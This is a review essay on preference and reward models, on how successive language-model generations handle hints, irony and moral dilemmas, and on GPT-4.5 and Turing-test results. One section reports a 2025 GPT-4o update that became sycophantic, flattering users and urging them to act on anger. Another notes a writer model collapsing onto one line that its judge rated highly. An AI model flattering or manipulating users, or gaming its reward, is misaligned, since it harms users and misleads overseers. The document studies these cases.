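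On the most contested HelpSteer2 pairs, even the best of the large models misjudged the split between raters by 18 percentage points on average. Always guessing 50/50 would have been off by at most 17, because the researchers had selected pairs on which at least a third of raters disagreed with the majority, though it would do badly on ordinary pairs. Selecting pairs this way also makes it less impressive that much smaller models, which Ni and colleagues trained on human labels, were off by only 9 to 11 points on the contested pairs. On a random sample, these small models could not tell which pairs would divide raters. On hate speech and negative emotions, however, they predicted disagreement better than any of the large models.

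### Which votes the model learns from

Before choosing StackExchange, Wang and colleagues trained the same 7B model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums, so the runs differed only in the source of the data.

| Source of votes | Chatbot Arena users' choices | Questions with right answers |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 62.8% | 62.1% |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% |
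| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% |

On human preferences, models trained on the best and worst forums scored 7.7 points apart. In the fine-tuning experiment, increasing model size from 7 to 72 billion parameters without forum training added only 1.4 to 2 points. The choice of forum evidently mattered much more than a tenfold difference in size.

It is less clear what makes StackExchange better, because the forums differ in their subjects, their users and their reasons for voting. Subject matter seems less important than one might expect, since votes on mathematics alone worked just as well for predicting preferences in general conversation. Perhaps mathematicians vote for correct and clear explanations, which people also value elsewhere, while Reddit users may vote more for jokes or for opinions they share.

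The fine-tuning results also suggest that good labels can replace a large amount of data. For the 7B model, 7,000 pairs labelled by trained annotators worked as well as 100,000 labelled by an AI. With both forum training and the annotators' pairs, the 7B model matched the 72B model trained on those pairs alone.

### Small models trained on checked comparisons

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, set out to improve the quality of comparisons on a much larger scale. They collected 40 million pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million of them. The selection had two stages:

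- People checked a small set of pairs under a strict protocol. They could use search engines and AI tools but had to make the final decision themselves. The researchers then looked for pairs similar to those that their current preference model got wrong, and had language models label these with the help of similar human-checked examples. After eight rounds, they had about a million pairs.
- For the remaining millions, the researchers relied on automatic checks. They compared each original label with the predictions of the best preference model so far and of another trained only on human-checked pairs. Language models decided many of the cases where a label and a prediction disagreed.

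They used the result to train models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The table compares these with three leading older models by their average score on seven benchmarks and their score on a test based on Chatbot Arena users' choices.

| Preference model | Average of seven benchmarks | Users' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 62.2 |
| Older Skywork, Gemma 2 27B | 71.2 | 63.6 |
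| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| New Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 70.9 | 65.3 |
| New Skywork, Qwen3 1.7B | 75.2 | 67.6 |
| New Skywork, Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 69.5 |
| New Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 79.3 | 70.6 |
| New Skywork, Llama 3.2 1B | 72.3 | 66.6 |
| New Skywork, Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1 | 69.1 |
| New Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8 | 77.3 |

The 0.6B model predicted users' choices slightly better than the 70B one, and the 1.7B model also beat the 70B one on the overall average. The clearest comparison is between the old and new Skywork models based on Llama 3.1 8B, which have the same size and pretraining. The new one is 15 points better at predicting users' choices. This is further evidence that something other than disagreement among raters kept the forum-trained models at around 63%.

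The new model was trained on far more comparisons as well as better ones, so Liu and colleagues tested the effects of quantity and quality separately. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on their starting model. About 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8B model to outperform the 70B one. Adding rejected pairs with their labels reversed raised the 8B Llama model's average from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the rejected labels were the wrong way round.

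The way annotators checked the pairs also mattered. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the average score by 0.4 points. With notes on what a good answer to each request should contain, the gain was 1.1 points, and with the full protocol, including search engines and other tools, it was 3.2. The best labels therefore reflect careful judgements by people who have looked things up, which may differ from what a typical user would choose on first reading. These labels probably help most on benchmarks that test correctness.

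Larger models still do better when trained on the same data. From 0.6B to 8B, the Qwen3 models gained 5.3 points at predicting users' choices, though each increase in size added less than the one before. Size helped most where style is misleading. One benchmark has easy pairs, in which the better answer also has the more attractive style, and hard pairs, in which the worse answer does. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3 model, accuracy rose from 90% to 92% on easy pairs and from 55% to 70% on hard ones. The old 70B model scored 92% on easy pairs and 54% on hard ones, about the same as the 0.6B Qwen3 model.

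The two 8B models have about the same number of parameters and were trained on the same comparisons, but the Llama version predicted users' choices almost 7 points better. Something about the starting models other than size must matter. The highest scores may overstate how well these models would do with new users, because the training comparisons come from over 40 public collections and some may closely resemble the tests.

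### Judges that reason first

The models described so far give a score without explanation. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to write out their reasoning before choosing the better answer. For a mathematics or programming question, the model first solves the problem itself. For ordinary conversation, it lists criteria, weights them and uses them to compare the answers. The model is trained first on about 9,000 examples of reasoning by stronger models, then with reinforcement learning that rewards it for choosing the answer labelled as better.

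One question was about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained without the reasoning examples chose the answer with the longer and neater list. RM-R1 gave accuracy the most weight, identified some of the listed symptoms as not typical of the disease, and chose the other answer.

Chen and colleagues also trained a 32B model on the same data to give only its choice, without reasoning. It averaged 77.4 on three benchmarks, compared with 81.2 for the reasoning version. The reasoning version also beat the older 70B and 340B preference models they tested, which averaged 78.8 and 77.1. Smaller reasoning versions scored lower, averaging 73.9 at 7B and 77.8 at 14B. Larger models also improved more from the training, but this trend is uncertain because it is based on only three sizes.

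Training seems to help mostly on difficult comparisons. In ordinary conversation, the untrained 32B model chose the better answer 95.8% of the time, compared with 95.3% for RM-R1. On conversations with deliberately misleading answers, RM-R1 raised accuracy from 74.3% to 83.1%. Better data may achieve similar results with less compute. On the same three benchmarks, the 1.7B Skywork model, which does not reason, averages 82.4. This comparison is rough because the two papers do not score every model identically.

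Reasoning seems less useful for predicting disagreement. Ni and colleagues took models trained to reason on problems with verifiable answers and compared them with ordinary assistants built on the same base models. On the most contested items, the reasoning models gave the better estimate in only 18% of comparisons. In a sample of outputs, the reasoning models' answers were mostly based on the assumption that every rater would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the assistants' answers took raters' different backgrounds into account. Asking ordinary assistants to think step by step did help, so the problem is probably the type of training rather than reasoning itself.

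### Accurate judges as teachers

Developers mainly use preference models to train assistants, and the most accurate judge is not always the best for this purpose. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied this with short stories. They trained a 32B model on Reddit users' votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They used this model to label the data for smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They then used the smaller judges to train models to write stories, with the judge repeatedly choosing the better of two new attempts. The 32B model rated the final stories.

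At every size, judges that reasoned before choosing were more accurate on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight comparisons, judges that gave only their choice produced better writers, according to the 32B model. A partly trained reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy also produced a better writer than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. This may be because the test used stories by people, while the writers' stories became increasingly unlike human ones during training. The two kinds of judge were also trained with different methods, so reasoning may not explain the difference between them.

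Larger judges generally produced better writers, even when the judge was already larger than the writer. In a formula fitted to 16 training runs, doubling the size of a judge that gives only its choice improves the writer by 136 Elo points, so the 32B model would prefer the new writer's stories about 69% of the time. Doubling the size of the writer adds 176 points, which corresponds to a preference rate of about 73%.

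No people rated the finished stories, and the 32B model's ratings seem to be a poor guide to what people would like. In one training run, 94% of the highest-rated writer's stories began with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues had a different language model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those by the writers trained without reasoning in 42 pairs, which is close to chance.

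## Successive model generations on the same tests

Comparing model generations rarely shows which of the many changes between them mattered, but it can show whether size alone determines performance, because some recent models outperform much larger old ones. Yu and colleagues tested newer base models on the 600 hints from the study by Ruis and colleagues, without solved examples in the prompt, and compared the results with GPT-3's published score.

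### Small new base models against GPT-3

The table also lists the amount of training text and compute used for each model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, by OLMo 2's developers Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), gives the figures for that model. The compute for Qwen3 is calculated with the usual rule.

| Base model | Training tokens | Compute (10²³ FLOPs) | Hints understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 0.3 trillion | 3.1 | 57.7% |
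| OLMo 2 7B | 4.05 trillion | 1.8 | 71.7% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5.6 trillion | 4.6 | 70.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6.6 trillion | 13 | 75.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 36 trillion | 1.3 | 63.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 36 trillion | 3.7 | 67.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 trillion | 8.6 | 69.5% |

GPT-3 has 25 times as many parameters as OLMo 2 7B and almost 300 times as many as the smallest Qwen3 model, but both smaller models did better. They also took less compute to train, so neither parameter count nor training compute alone determines how well a base model understands hints.

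Size still seems to help within a generation, but unevenly. The Qwen3 models share their training text, and their accuracy rose by almost 6 points from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. OLMo 2 13B scored slightly below the 7B model despite having more parameters and training text, although Yu and colleagues say that accuracy consistently grows with size. With 600 questions, a score of around 70% has a standard error of almost 2 points, so the 7B and 13B models may be equally good. The 32B model's 4-point lead over the 7B model is not much larger than chance could produce.

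### What the newer models had that GPT-3 lacked

More training text is probably not enough to explain why these models understand hints better. The Chinchilla formula predicts nearly the same loss for GPT-3 and a 7B model trained on 4 trillion tokens. With the published constants, it predicts a clearly higher loss for Qwen3 0.6B (2.18) than for GPT-3 (2.00). This argument holds only if the formula is at least roughly right so far outside the original experiments.

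The training text may also be better. Over 95% of OLMo 2's pretraining text comes from the web, but for the shorter midtraining stage Walsh and colleagues kept only web pages that two classifiers rated well. One classifier gives high scores to academic topics and polished writing. The other was trained with simple explanations from Reddit and requests paired with good answers as its examples of good text. This filtering favours text in which someone responds to a question, which is also what the test is about.

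Midtraining also included instruction data. For the 7B model, 16.6% of the 50-billion-token mix, or about 8 billion tokens, came from FLAN, the collection of standard language tasks on which OpenAI's researchers had tuned a copy of GPT-3. Another 2.5% was questions and answers from Stack Exchange. In Olmo 3, the next generation, Ettinger and colleagues reduced FLAN to 5% of the midtraining mix but added 1.1 billion tokens from Tulu 3 SFT, a dataset made for tuning assistants. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* says that earlier Qwen models were used to write trillions of tokens of Qwen3's pretraining text, including instructions and question-answering.

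FLAN alone is an unlikely explanation, because Flan-T5, which Google tuned on tasks of this kind, interpreted only 60.8% of the hints correctly with 11 billion parameters. Instruction data may instead have taught the newer models what kind of answer a prompt calls for. When Ruis and colleagues showed GPT-3 five solved examples, its accuracy rose to 68.7%, only 3 points below that of OLMo 2 7B without examples. Much of the 14-point gap could therefore come from familiarity with the format. Yu and colleagues did not repeat the test with examples, which would have shown how much of the gap remains. Researchers could also test the same OLMo 2 model before and after midtraining, because Walsh and colleagues released thousands of intermediate versions.

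The newer models may also have been trained on the test dialogues, which became public in 2020, the year of GPT-3's release. Walsh and colleagues removed FLAN documents that overlapped with their evaluation tasks, but the benchmarks they report for base models cover knowledge, reading and mathematics, so this filter does little to keep the dialogues out of the training data.

Some evidence suggests that memorisation matters little. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) adapted 718 exchanges from the same collection into Chinese, changing names, idioms and cultural references where necessary. Models can't have memorised the new wording. Eight assistants averaged 70.4% on the English exchanges and 70.0% on the Chinese ones, and three of the four Chinese models did better in Chinese. This is reassuring about the results for Qwen3, which was among them, though the paper tested tuned versions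 and did not include OLMo 2.

### Moral judgement across model updates

Newer models' judgements are not always closer to people's. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) compared 52 models with people on Moral Machine dilemmas, using the same distance measure as Takemoto's later survey.

| Models | Distance from people, oldest version first |
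|---|---|
| Gemma 2B (1, 1.1, 2) | 1.1, 1.2, 2.0 |
| Llama 7B or 8B (2, 3, 3.1) | 1.1, 0.8, 1.6 |
| Llama 70B (3, 3.1, 3.3) | 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (preview, later versions) | 0.9, up to 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet (3, 3.5, 3.5 of October 2024) | 1.2, 0.9, 1.0 |

Some of these changes are large compared with the effect of size. The distance doubled for the 8B Llama model between versions 3 and 3.1, while halving the distance in Takemoto's later survey took about a thousand times as many parameters. Most models judged at least 10,000 dilemmas, so random sampling error can't explain a difference this large. The number of parameters hardly changed, so the cause must be training or, for some models, the architecture.

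Models departed from human judgement in different ways. Gemma 2 2B tended to save the smaller group, which almost nobody would defend, so it may have misread the dilemmas. GPT-4o was further from people than GPT-4 (a distance of 0.9 to 1.0, against 0.6 to 0.8), but largely because it exaggerated common human preferences. For example, it nearly always put humans before pets and favoured pedestrians over passengers much more than people do.

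Updates can also reverse a model's preference. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers, with an effect of −0.7, and a later version favoured pedestrians just as strongly, at 0.7. People are close to neutral, at 0.1. Google probably didn't intend either result. Developers don't usually train models on such dilemmas, so these preferences may shift as a side effect of other changes.

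Claude Sonnet moved closer to human judgements between versions 3 and 3.5, as did the small Llama model between generations 2 and 3. Other updates moved models further away, so it makes sense that Takemoto's later regression found no overall effect of release date. Training could still have had large effects that cancelled out.

### Better base models and a growing loss from post-training

On Psych-201, the collection of transcripts from psychological experiments, Binz and colleagues found that base models from Alibaba's Qwen family predicted people better with each generation. But the damage from instruction tuning also grew:

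| Generation | Average loss from instruction tuning (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

With the same assumed standard deviation (0.6), a d of 0.02 lowers a typical probability of 50% for the actual response to 49.4%, and a d of 0.16 lowers it to 45.4%. The second loss is still modest, but eight times as large as for Qwen2.

These numbers compare each assistant with its own base model. They do not show that a Qwen3.5 assistant predicts people worse than a Qwen2 assistant, because the Qwen3.5 assistant starts from a better base model.

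The biggest increase came with Qwen3, when the developers changed their post-training considerably. They trained the large models on long chains of reasoning, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, then added a more general stage, and distilled the results into the smaller models. If training for correct answers makes models worse at predicting people's mistakes, as Binz and colleagues suggest, more of it would do more harm. The timing fits this explanation, but much else also changed between these generations.

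Instruction data in pretraining should make the gap look smaller, so it is unlikely to explain the growing loss. But the trend comes from a single developer and may not hold for others.

### Irony, jokes and implied meaning in current models

PILAPS also shows how recent models compare with people on harder material. Cao and colleagues took 60 scenes from the American sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and 60 from the Chinese sitcom *My Own Swordsman*. In a third of them, the model has to pick the ending that makes a joke work. In the others, it has to recognise irony or explain why someone gave an odd reply, such as one that seems to change the subject. Ten native speakers of each language, all from the University of Cambridge, answered the same questions.

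| | English scenes | Chinese scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 76.7% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.6% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 50.6% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 41.1% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.6% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.0% | 25.6% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released in 2026, did better than the native speakers in both languages. In English, Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, did no better than a model with 4 billion parameters, and in Chinese it did no better than guessing. With only 60 scenes per language, differences of a few points mean little, but these gaps are much larger.

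Gemini's lead over people may partly reflect memory of the scripts. Cao and colleagues shortened the scenes and changed the characters' names but kept the original dialogue, and transcripts of the American show are freely available online. The correct ending of each joke is the punchline from the script. Gemini was also furthest ahead of people on jokes, by 12 points in English and 18 in Chinese, while on odd replies in Chinese it was about level with them.

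On the short exchanges with hints, Gemini got 85.8% right in English, about the same as the human average of 86.2% in the original study. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another model from 2026, got only 65.8%, far below GPT-4's 81.8% in the older test. The studies used different prompts and slightly different sets of exchanges, and Cao and colleagues turned off the models' built-in reasoning where they could. Turning it off may have lowered some models' scores, since asking models to think step by step raised the average on the English exchanges by almost 6 points.

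Models also made different mistakes from people. In the Chinese scenes, 15% of people's misunderstandings of irony came from taking the words literally, compared with 76% of models'. The difference was smaller in English, at 45% for people and 54% for models. Asking models to consider what the speaker thinks or wants reduced literal errors, while asking them to reason step by step slightly increased such errors.

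Among small models, newer ones were not consistently better. Cao and colleagues tested four models from 2025 and 2026 with about 3 to 4 billion parameters, made by Google, Mistral, Cohere and Hugging Face. They averaged between 45% and 47% across all the English tasks, below the 51% of Llama 3.2 3B from 2024, but all four beat it in Chinese. Qwen3 4B was well ahead of the four in both languages, which suggests that training matters a good deal at this size and that newer models are not always better trained.

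Results within one generation differed even more for sarcasm. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) measured how many difficult sarcastic posts models recognised. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini recognised 26% and its successor GPT-5 Mini recognised 99%, but GPT-5 Nano, the cheapest version of the same generation, recognised only 5%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had already reached 96%, and versions 2.0 and 2.5 recognised all the posts. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these models, but Nano is probably smaller than Mini. If so, a newer generation does not always make up for a smaller size.

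### Beliefs and social norms

Progress looks greatest on classic tests of mental-state reasoning. In the Sally-Anne test, someone moves an object while its owner is away, and the test-taker predicts where the owner will look for it. In Strange Stories, the test-taker explains why characters say things that aren't true, for instance because they are lying or being sarcastic. In 2023, most language models did worse on some of these tests than children aged 7 to 10.

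de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, repeated the tests with GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini. GPT-5 answered every question in both tests correctly, and the others made only a few mistakes. However, the Sally-Anne test is so famous that models have certainly read about it.

de Haan and colleagues therefore wrote 14 new stories based on changes that had confused GPT-3. The newer models handled most of them but failed almost completely on two of the seven types of change. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and while he is at school, Lin moves it to a suitcase. The flower is probably in plain view when he comes back, so he has no need to search for it. Claude answered that he would look on the chest and called the story a "classic false belief task".

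The researchers think the models fail because they can't picture the scene. Claude's comment suggests that it may also have recognised the famous test and given the famous answer. Both explanations could be true, and a handful of stories can't show which matters more. The study also has no human scores for the new stories, so it is unclear how many people would make the same mistake.

On the altered stories, Claude earned 71% of the available points when it reasoned before answering and 50% when it didn't. The two versions did about equally well on the Sally-Anne and Strange Stories tests. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, rather than giving them a new kind of social understanding.

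Much of the progress on these tests could come from more careful reading rather than better reasoning about beliefs. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) separates reasoning about beliefs from keeping track of the facts in a story, such as where each object is. Once models had a reliable record of those facts, most of their errors disappeared. More careful reading is useful, but it would help less with a case like Juan's reply, where there is little to keep track of and the difficulty is working out what he means.

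Models can be very good at predicting ordinary social norms. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) asked GPT-4.5 how appropriate people would find the behaviour in 555 everyday scenarios. Its predictions explained 89% of the variation in people's average ratings. Outperforming an individual at this is easier than it sounds, because each person's rating partly reflects personal taste, which averages out across people. The result also doesn't show whether the model can identify which norms people disagree on.

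### Progress in knowledge and progress in judgement

Developers usually use tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming to show that a new generation of models is better. OLMo 2 has been tested both on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, and on understanding hints. Its MMLU score rose from 63.7 at 7 billion parameters to 67.5 at 13 billion, while its accuracy on hints fell by about a point. From 13 to 32 billion parameters, its MMLU score rose by 7 points and its accuracy on hints by 5.

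Qwen3 shows a similar mismatch. Its developers report that the 4B base model performs about as well on standard benchmarks as Qwen2.5 7B, which scored 74.4 on MMLU according to Walsh and colleagues. Qwen3 4B thus seems to have about as much knowledge as OLMo 2 32B, which scored 74.9, but the share of hints it interpreted correctly was 6 percentage points lower.

A model's knowledge is an even poorer guide to how closely its moral preferences match people's. The base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Nemo 12B score 70.6 and 69.5 on MMLU. In the Moral Machine dilemmas, the tuned Gemma model's preferences were a distance of about 2.0 from people's, while the tuned Mistral model's were 0.8 to 0.9 away. Llama 3.3 70B scores 85.9 on MMLU after tuning but understood only 41% of the English sitcom scenes.

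Developers can also raise a particular score without changing much else. During midtraining, OLMo 2 7B's score on school mathematics problems rose from 24 to 68, while its MMLU score rose by only 4 points. Walsh and colleagues had noticed that the model was weak at mathematics, so they added mathematical text, including the benchmark's own training problems. Few developers put the same effort into hints or moral dilemmas, so progress on those depends more on what a model learns incidentally.

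Knowledge seems to be a better guide to how well a model predicts groups' answers, since models' SimBench scores closely tracked their scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning. A model that knows more about a country probably also knows more about what people there think, but knowing more facts does little to determine how strongly a model should prefer pedestrians to passengers.

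## How people rate larger and newer models in conversation

Most of the tests in earlier sections compare a model's answers with an answer key or a record of what people did. Users judge a model more informally, by talking to it, and developers cite these judgements when they claim a new model understands people better. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is a useful case because the company presented it as both its largest model and its best for conversation.

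### GPT-4.5

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) says the model better understands "subtle cues or implicit expectations". In one example, a user says they are having a tough time after failing a test. GPT-4.5 sympathises in a few sentences, adds that one test does not define a person, and asks whether the user wants to talk or be distracted. The answer shown for comparison is a numbered list of six suggestions, such as working out what went wrong and making a study plan.

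The user has not asked for anything, so the model has to infer what kind of reply would help. Many people would probably find the short answer more considerate, but both answers begin with sympathy for the user's distress. They differ mainly in what comes next, which post-training strongly influences.

OpenAI also had testers compare the model's answers with those of GPT-4o, its existing general-purpose model. DeepBenchmark's *GPT-4.5* lists the results by type of query:

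| Type of query | Testers preferred GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|
| Creative | 56.8% |
| Everyday | 57.0% |
| Professional | 63.2% |

Kantrowitz's *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* (2025) quotes Chen giving higher figures on launch day, 60% for everyday use and "almost" 70% for knowledge work. Even those would be modest leads. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On GPT-4.5* quotes a comment that the original GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by about 70 to 30. Mowshowitz also wished testers had been given an "about the same" option. If testers saw no real difference in half the everyday pairs and chose at random in those, a 57% total would mean that they preferred GPT-4.5 in 64% of the others.

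The gain in factual knowledge was clearer than the gain in preference rates. On SimpleQA, a test of short but difficult factual questions, GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. Accuracy and preference rates are on different scales, but the SimpleQA result fits the evidence that larger models recall more facts.

Other comparisons gave mixed results. GPT-4.5 reached the top of Chatbot Arena, though Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena* reports that xAI's Grok 3 tied with it for first place overall. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, posted answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o to five prompts without revealing which was which. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that voters preferred GPT-4o in four of the five rounds. With so few prompts, GPT-4o would win at least four rounds 19% of the time even if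 each were a coin toss. Still, Mowshowitz, who thinks GPT-4.5 has better taste, also preferred GPT-4o's answer in three rounds.

Willison lists GPT-4.5 at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, against $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. When OpenAI (2025) introduced GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it said it would switch off GPT-4.5 for developers on 14 July because GPT-4.1 did as well or better on many key capabilities at much lower cost. *OpenAI replaces GPT-4.5 with GPT-4.1 family plus o3 and o4-mini* lists GPT-4.1 at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. Paying ChatGPT users kept access to GPT-4.5 for longer, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give 27 June 2026 as the date of its retirement from ChatGPT.

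OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4.5 is weak evidence against large models for conversation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said people had emailed "with such passion" asking the company never to stop offering the model, and OpenAI promised to carry its humour and nuance into later models. GPT-4.5's advantage may have been real but too small for most customers to pay 15 to 30 times as much.

### What else changed along with size

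OpenAI has not published the size of either model, and size was only one of several differences between them. The company says it scaled up both compute and data for GPT-4.5 and changed the architecture and optimisation. Karpathy put GPT-4.5's pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's. The GPT-4.5 system card (OpenAI, 2025) also describes the model as more than ten times as computationally efficient as GPT-4, so pretraining used better methods as well as more resources.

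OpenAI also scaled up post-training. It developed new techniques for training large models with data derived from smaller ones, and says these techniques improved the model's "understanding of nuance" and made its conversation more natural. OpenAI therefore credits post-training with much of the quality that many users noticed.

A smaller model could teach a larger one about nuance if it had extra information about users, as in *Mind2Dialogue*, or if people or a preference model chose the best of many answers it produced. OpenAI does not explain how it produced the data, but it may have given the smaller model this kind of extra information.

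A month after releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI updated GPT-4o. Early testers reported that the new version seemed to better understand the "implied intent" behind their prompts, especially in creative work. OpenAI had said something very similar about GPT-4.5. The company released several such updates to GPT-4o, each involving new post-training. The testers' impressions are weak evidence, but they suggest that a model can seem more perceptive without becoming larger.

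There is similar evidence from other companies' models. The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it describes as significantly smaller, outperformed GPT-4.5 in many areas, and suggests that progress in synthetic training data was one reason. Anthropic has not published that model's size either, and a model can do better on benchmarks without being better at understanding hints.

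A fair way to test the effect of model size is to give a small and a large base model the same post-training and have people compare their responses. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT but has published no similar comparison for GPT-4.5.

### One model with two prompts

A Turing test provides a cleaner comparison because it shows how much people's ratings can change while a model's parameters stay the same. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), a judge exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which one was human. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers, and analysed 1,023 rounds. An AI system's win rate is how often judges chose it over the real person, so 50% means judges could not tell them apart.

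The basic prompt explained that the model was in a Turing test, instructed it to convince the judge that it was human, and included practical information such as recent news. A longer prompt added the persona of a quiet 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture, uses some slang and knows little about the wider world. It also instructed the model to keep most replies under five words, with no full stop at the end.

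| Model | Basic prompt | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | Not tested |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate and raised Llama's by 18 percentage points. Judges then chose GPT-4.5 significantly more often than the real people it competed with, although its parameters and training had not changed. Jones and Bergen had picked both models and the persona after a pilot study with seven models and five prompts, so other combinations would probably show smaller gains.

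GPT-4.5 did no better than Llama with the basic prompt but led by 17 percentage points with the persona. A larger model may be better at playing a character, or OpenAI may have trained GPT-4.5 more effectively to follow such instructions. The choice of judges mattered about as much as the choice of model. Llama with the persona won 45% of rounds with the students and 65% with the online workers. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students, who were judging fellow students, could check whether a witness knew the latest slang or campus lunch spots.

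The comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o is harder to interpret because the models differ in training as well as size. With the same basic prompt, GPT-4.5's win rate was 15 points higher. Comparing GPT-4o's 21% with GPT-4.5's 73% would be misleading because only GPT-4.5 had the persona. GPT-4o did about as well as ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which won 23% of rounds. Some judges chose ELIZA because it seemed rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect from an AI.

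The reasons judges gave most often for their verdicts were a witness's writing style (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%). They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. Verdicts were among the most accurate when judges decided a witness was human because it did not know something. A larger model's extra knowledge can therefore reveal that it is a machine, unless it is prompted to hide that knowledge.

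Jones and Bergen accept that style matters but argue that superficial tricks cannot explain the model's success, because it has to seem more human than a real person in the same round. This is a good argument against the idea that judges were merely easy to fool, but it is less convincing as evidence that GPT-4.5 understood them well. A typical game had only eight messages, and a character who writes a few words at a time gives a judge little to examine.

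The results suggest that GPT-4.5 can imitate people much better than it did with the basic prompt. Post-training gives assistants a helpful, knowledgeable manner, which is a disadvantage in this test, but a page of instructions was enough to change it.

### An update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

New post-training can also make a model's judgement worse. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that it said was better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as seeking people's approval, for instance by exploiting their quirks to make answers look better without improving them.

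According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as well as flattering them. Such a model may have correctly identified that someone is angry, but it wrongly treats agreement as the best response.

OpenAI trains GPT-4o with several rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI thinks each change looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

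A slight average preference for agreement among users who press a thumbs-up button would be enough to cause such a shift. The formula from Korbak and colleagues shows that reinforcement learning can turn a small difference in reward into near-certainty that the model will give the higher-rewarded response. This explanation is plausible but not established, because OpenAI does not say how much weight it gave the new reward, and several things changed at once. OpenAI did not list a change in model size among the causes.

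The update did well in automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it followed the users' ratings and released the update. The company later called this the wrong decision.

This case shows that people may like an answer when they read it and still not want a model that always answers that way. A preference rate combines these two judgements. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* adds that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and that no single default could suit all of them.

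### Requests that leave something out

Studies of incomplete requests rely less on human raters because they check what a model does. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 tasks with a simulated iPhone. In one task, a user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so they can each listen to a podcast with one earbud. The model has to connect the AirPods, but it should also notice that the sound is in stereo and balanced toward one side. Unless it switches to mono and centres the balance, each person will hear only part of the sound or the wrong volume. A model passes a task only if it meets every requirement.

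For four pairs of models from the same developer, the one that is larger or in a higher tier passed more often.

| Models | Smaller or lower tier | Larger or higher tier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (20B and 120B) | 9.8% | 16.1% |
| Llama 4 (Scout and Maverick) | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3 (Flash and Pro) | 30.2% | 38.5% |
| Claude 4.5 (Sonnet and Opus) | 28.3% | 39.5% |

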